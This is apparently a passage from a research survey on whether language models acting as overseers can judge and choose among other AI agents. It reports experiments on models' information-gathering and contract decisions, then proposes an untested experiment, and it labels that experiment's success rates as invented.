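The needless tests come from scenarios in which a model could pay to test a partner before starting work, but the test cost more than it was worth. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, yet six of the seven models bought it. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 had no value because no result would have led to a better decision. An overseer makes the same mistake if it probes agent 7 when it would give agent 7 the next task whatever the result.

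Models sometimes skipped useful tests as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen3.8 27B in 5.

The last column is the most relevant to incidental exposure. In these 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed more about a partner through the work itself. For example, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route, at 1.860. If it reserved both and a shipment got through, it would learn only that at least one route had worked, whereas using one route would show whether that adviser was right. Over all three jobs, starting with one route had an expected cost of 8.68, compared with 9.28 for starting with both.

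Chu and Huang then compared seven of these scenarios with matching ones in which the model could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit. Claude Sonnet 5 made the best first choice in all seven audit scenarios but in none of the seven where it had to learn from ordinary work. As an overseer, it might buy audits while overlooking what it could learn without them by assigning jobs differently. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first choice in all 14 scenarios, so not all models have this weakness.

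Some models adjusted in the right direction after seeing evidence about a partner, but paid for too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was a contract that rewarded good performance if the partner had failed a quality check, and the ordinary contract if it had passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead bought a more expensive guarantee after a failure and used the performance contract after a pass.

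In 24 scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, calculated from everything the model had seen, which is much like giving an overseer a perfect directory. They compared 396 pairs of valid answers from the seven models, with the same history for both answers in a pair. Adding the probabilities corrected 18 decisions and made 10 wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it corrected six and made five wrong. Most decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement, but the new mistakes show that a model can misuse correct probabilities. An overseer's software could instead calculate the expected loss for each option and give the model those figures, although Chu and Huang did not test this.

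### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model can build a directory of many agents across many domains from ordinary, unmarked outputs. The studies above each cover part of the problem:

| Study | Agents the model had to judge | What it saw of them | Marked results | Separate domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 answers each | No | No |
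| Chen | 1 scripted, plus 2 copies of itself | 11 games | No, only indirect signs | No |
| Pappu and colleagues | 3 teammates | The current discussion | No | Experts varied by question |
| Choi and colleagues (first experiment) | 2 | 50 results in total | Yes | No |
| Chu and Huang | Usually 1 or 2 | At most 3 rounds | Often, with the rules stated | In some scenarios |

The closest thing to a test with many agents and domains comes from research on search engines. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which systems rank language models for each query by the models' demonstrated competence, as a search engine ranks documents. The organizers expect millions of specialized models to exist one day and argue that written descriptions cannot capture what each does well. The task is more like looking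 up the best agent in a directory than compiling the directory while supervising other work.

A direct test could use the running example. Researchers would choose 20 agents and measure their true success rates in 30 domains, without showing the overseer the results. The overseer would then supervise 3,000 ordinary jobs, with nobody marking the outputs, and afterwards assign a new set of tasks. The researchers could compare four ways of assigning them. The success rates here are invented:

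| How the new tasks get assigned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Overseer with only the agent cards | 60% |
| Overseer with the cards and what it learned from the 3,000 jobs | 68% |
| Overseer with the true success rates | 75% |
| Software that always picks the highest true success rate | 80% |

With these numbers, exposure would add 8 points. The identification gap would be 7 points, because the overseer's own directory was less accurate than the true one. The leveraging gap would be 5 points, because the overseer did not always follow the true directory when given it. The test could be repeated with an orchestrator that favors a few agents, and again with some agents' models changed halfway through, to show how much of the 8-point gain remains in more realistic conditions.
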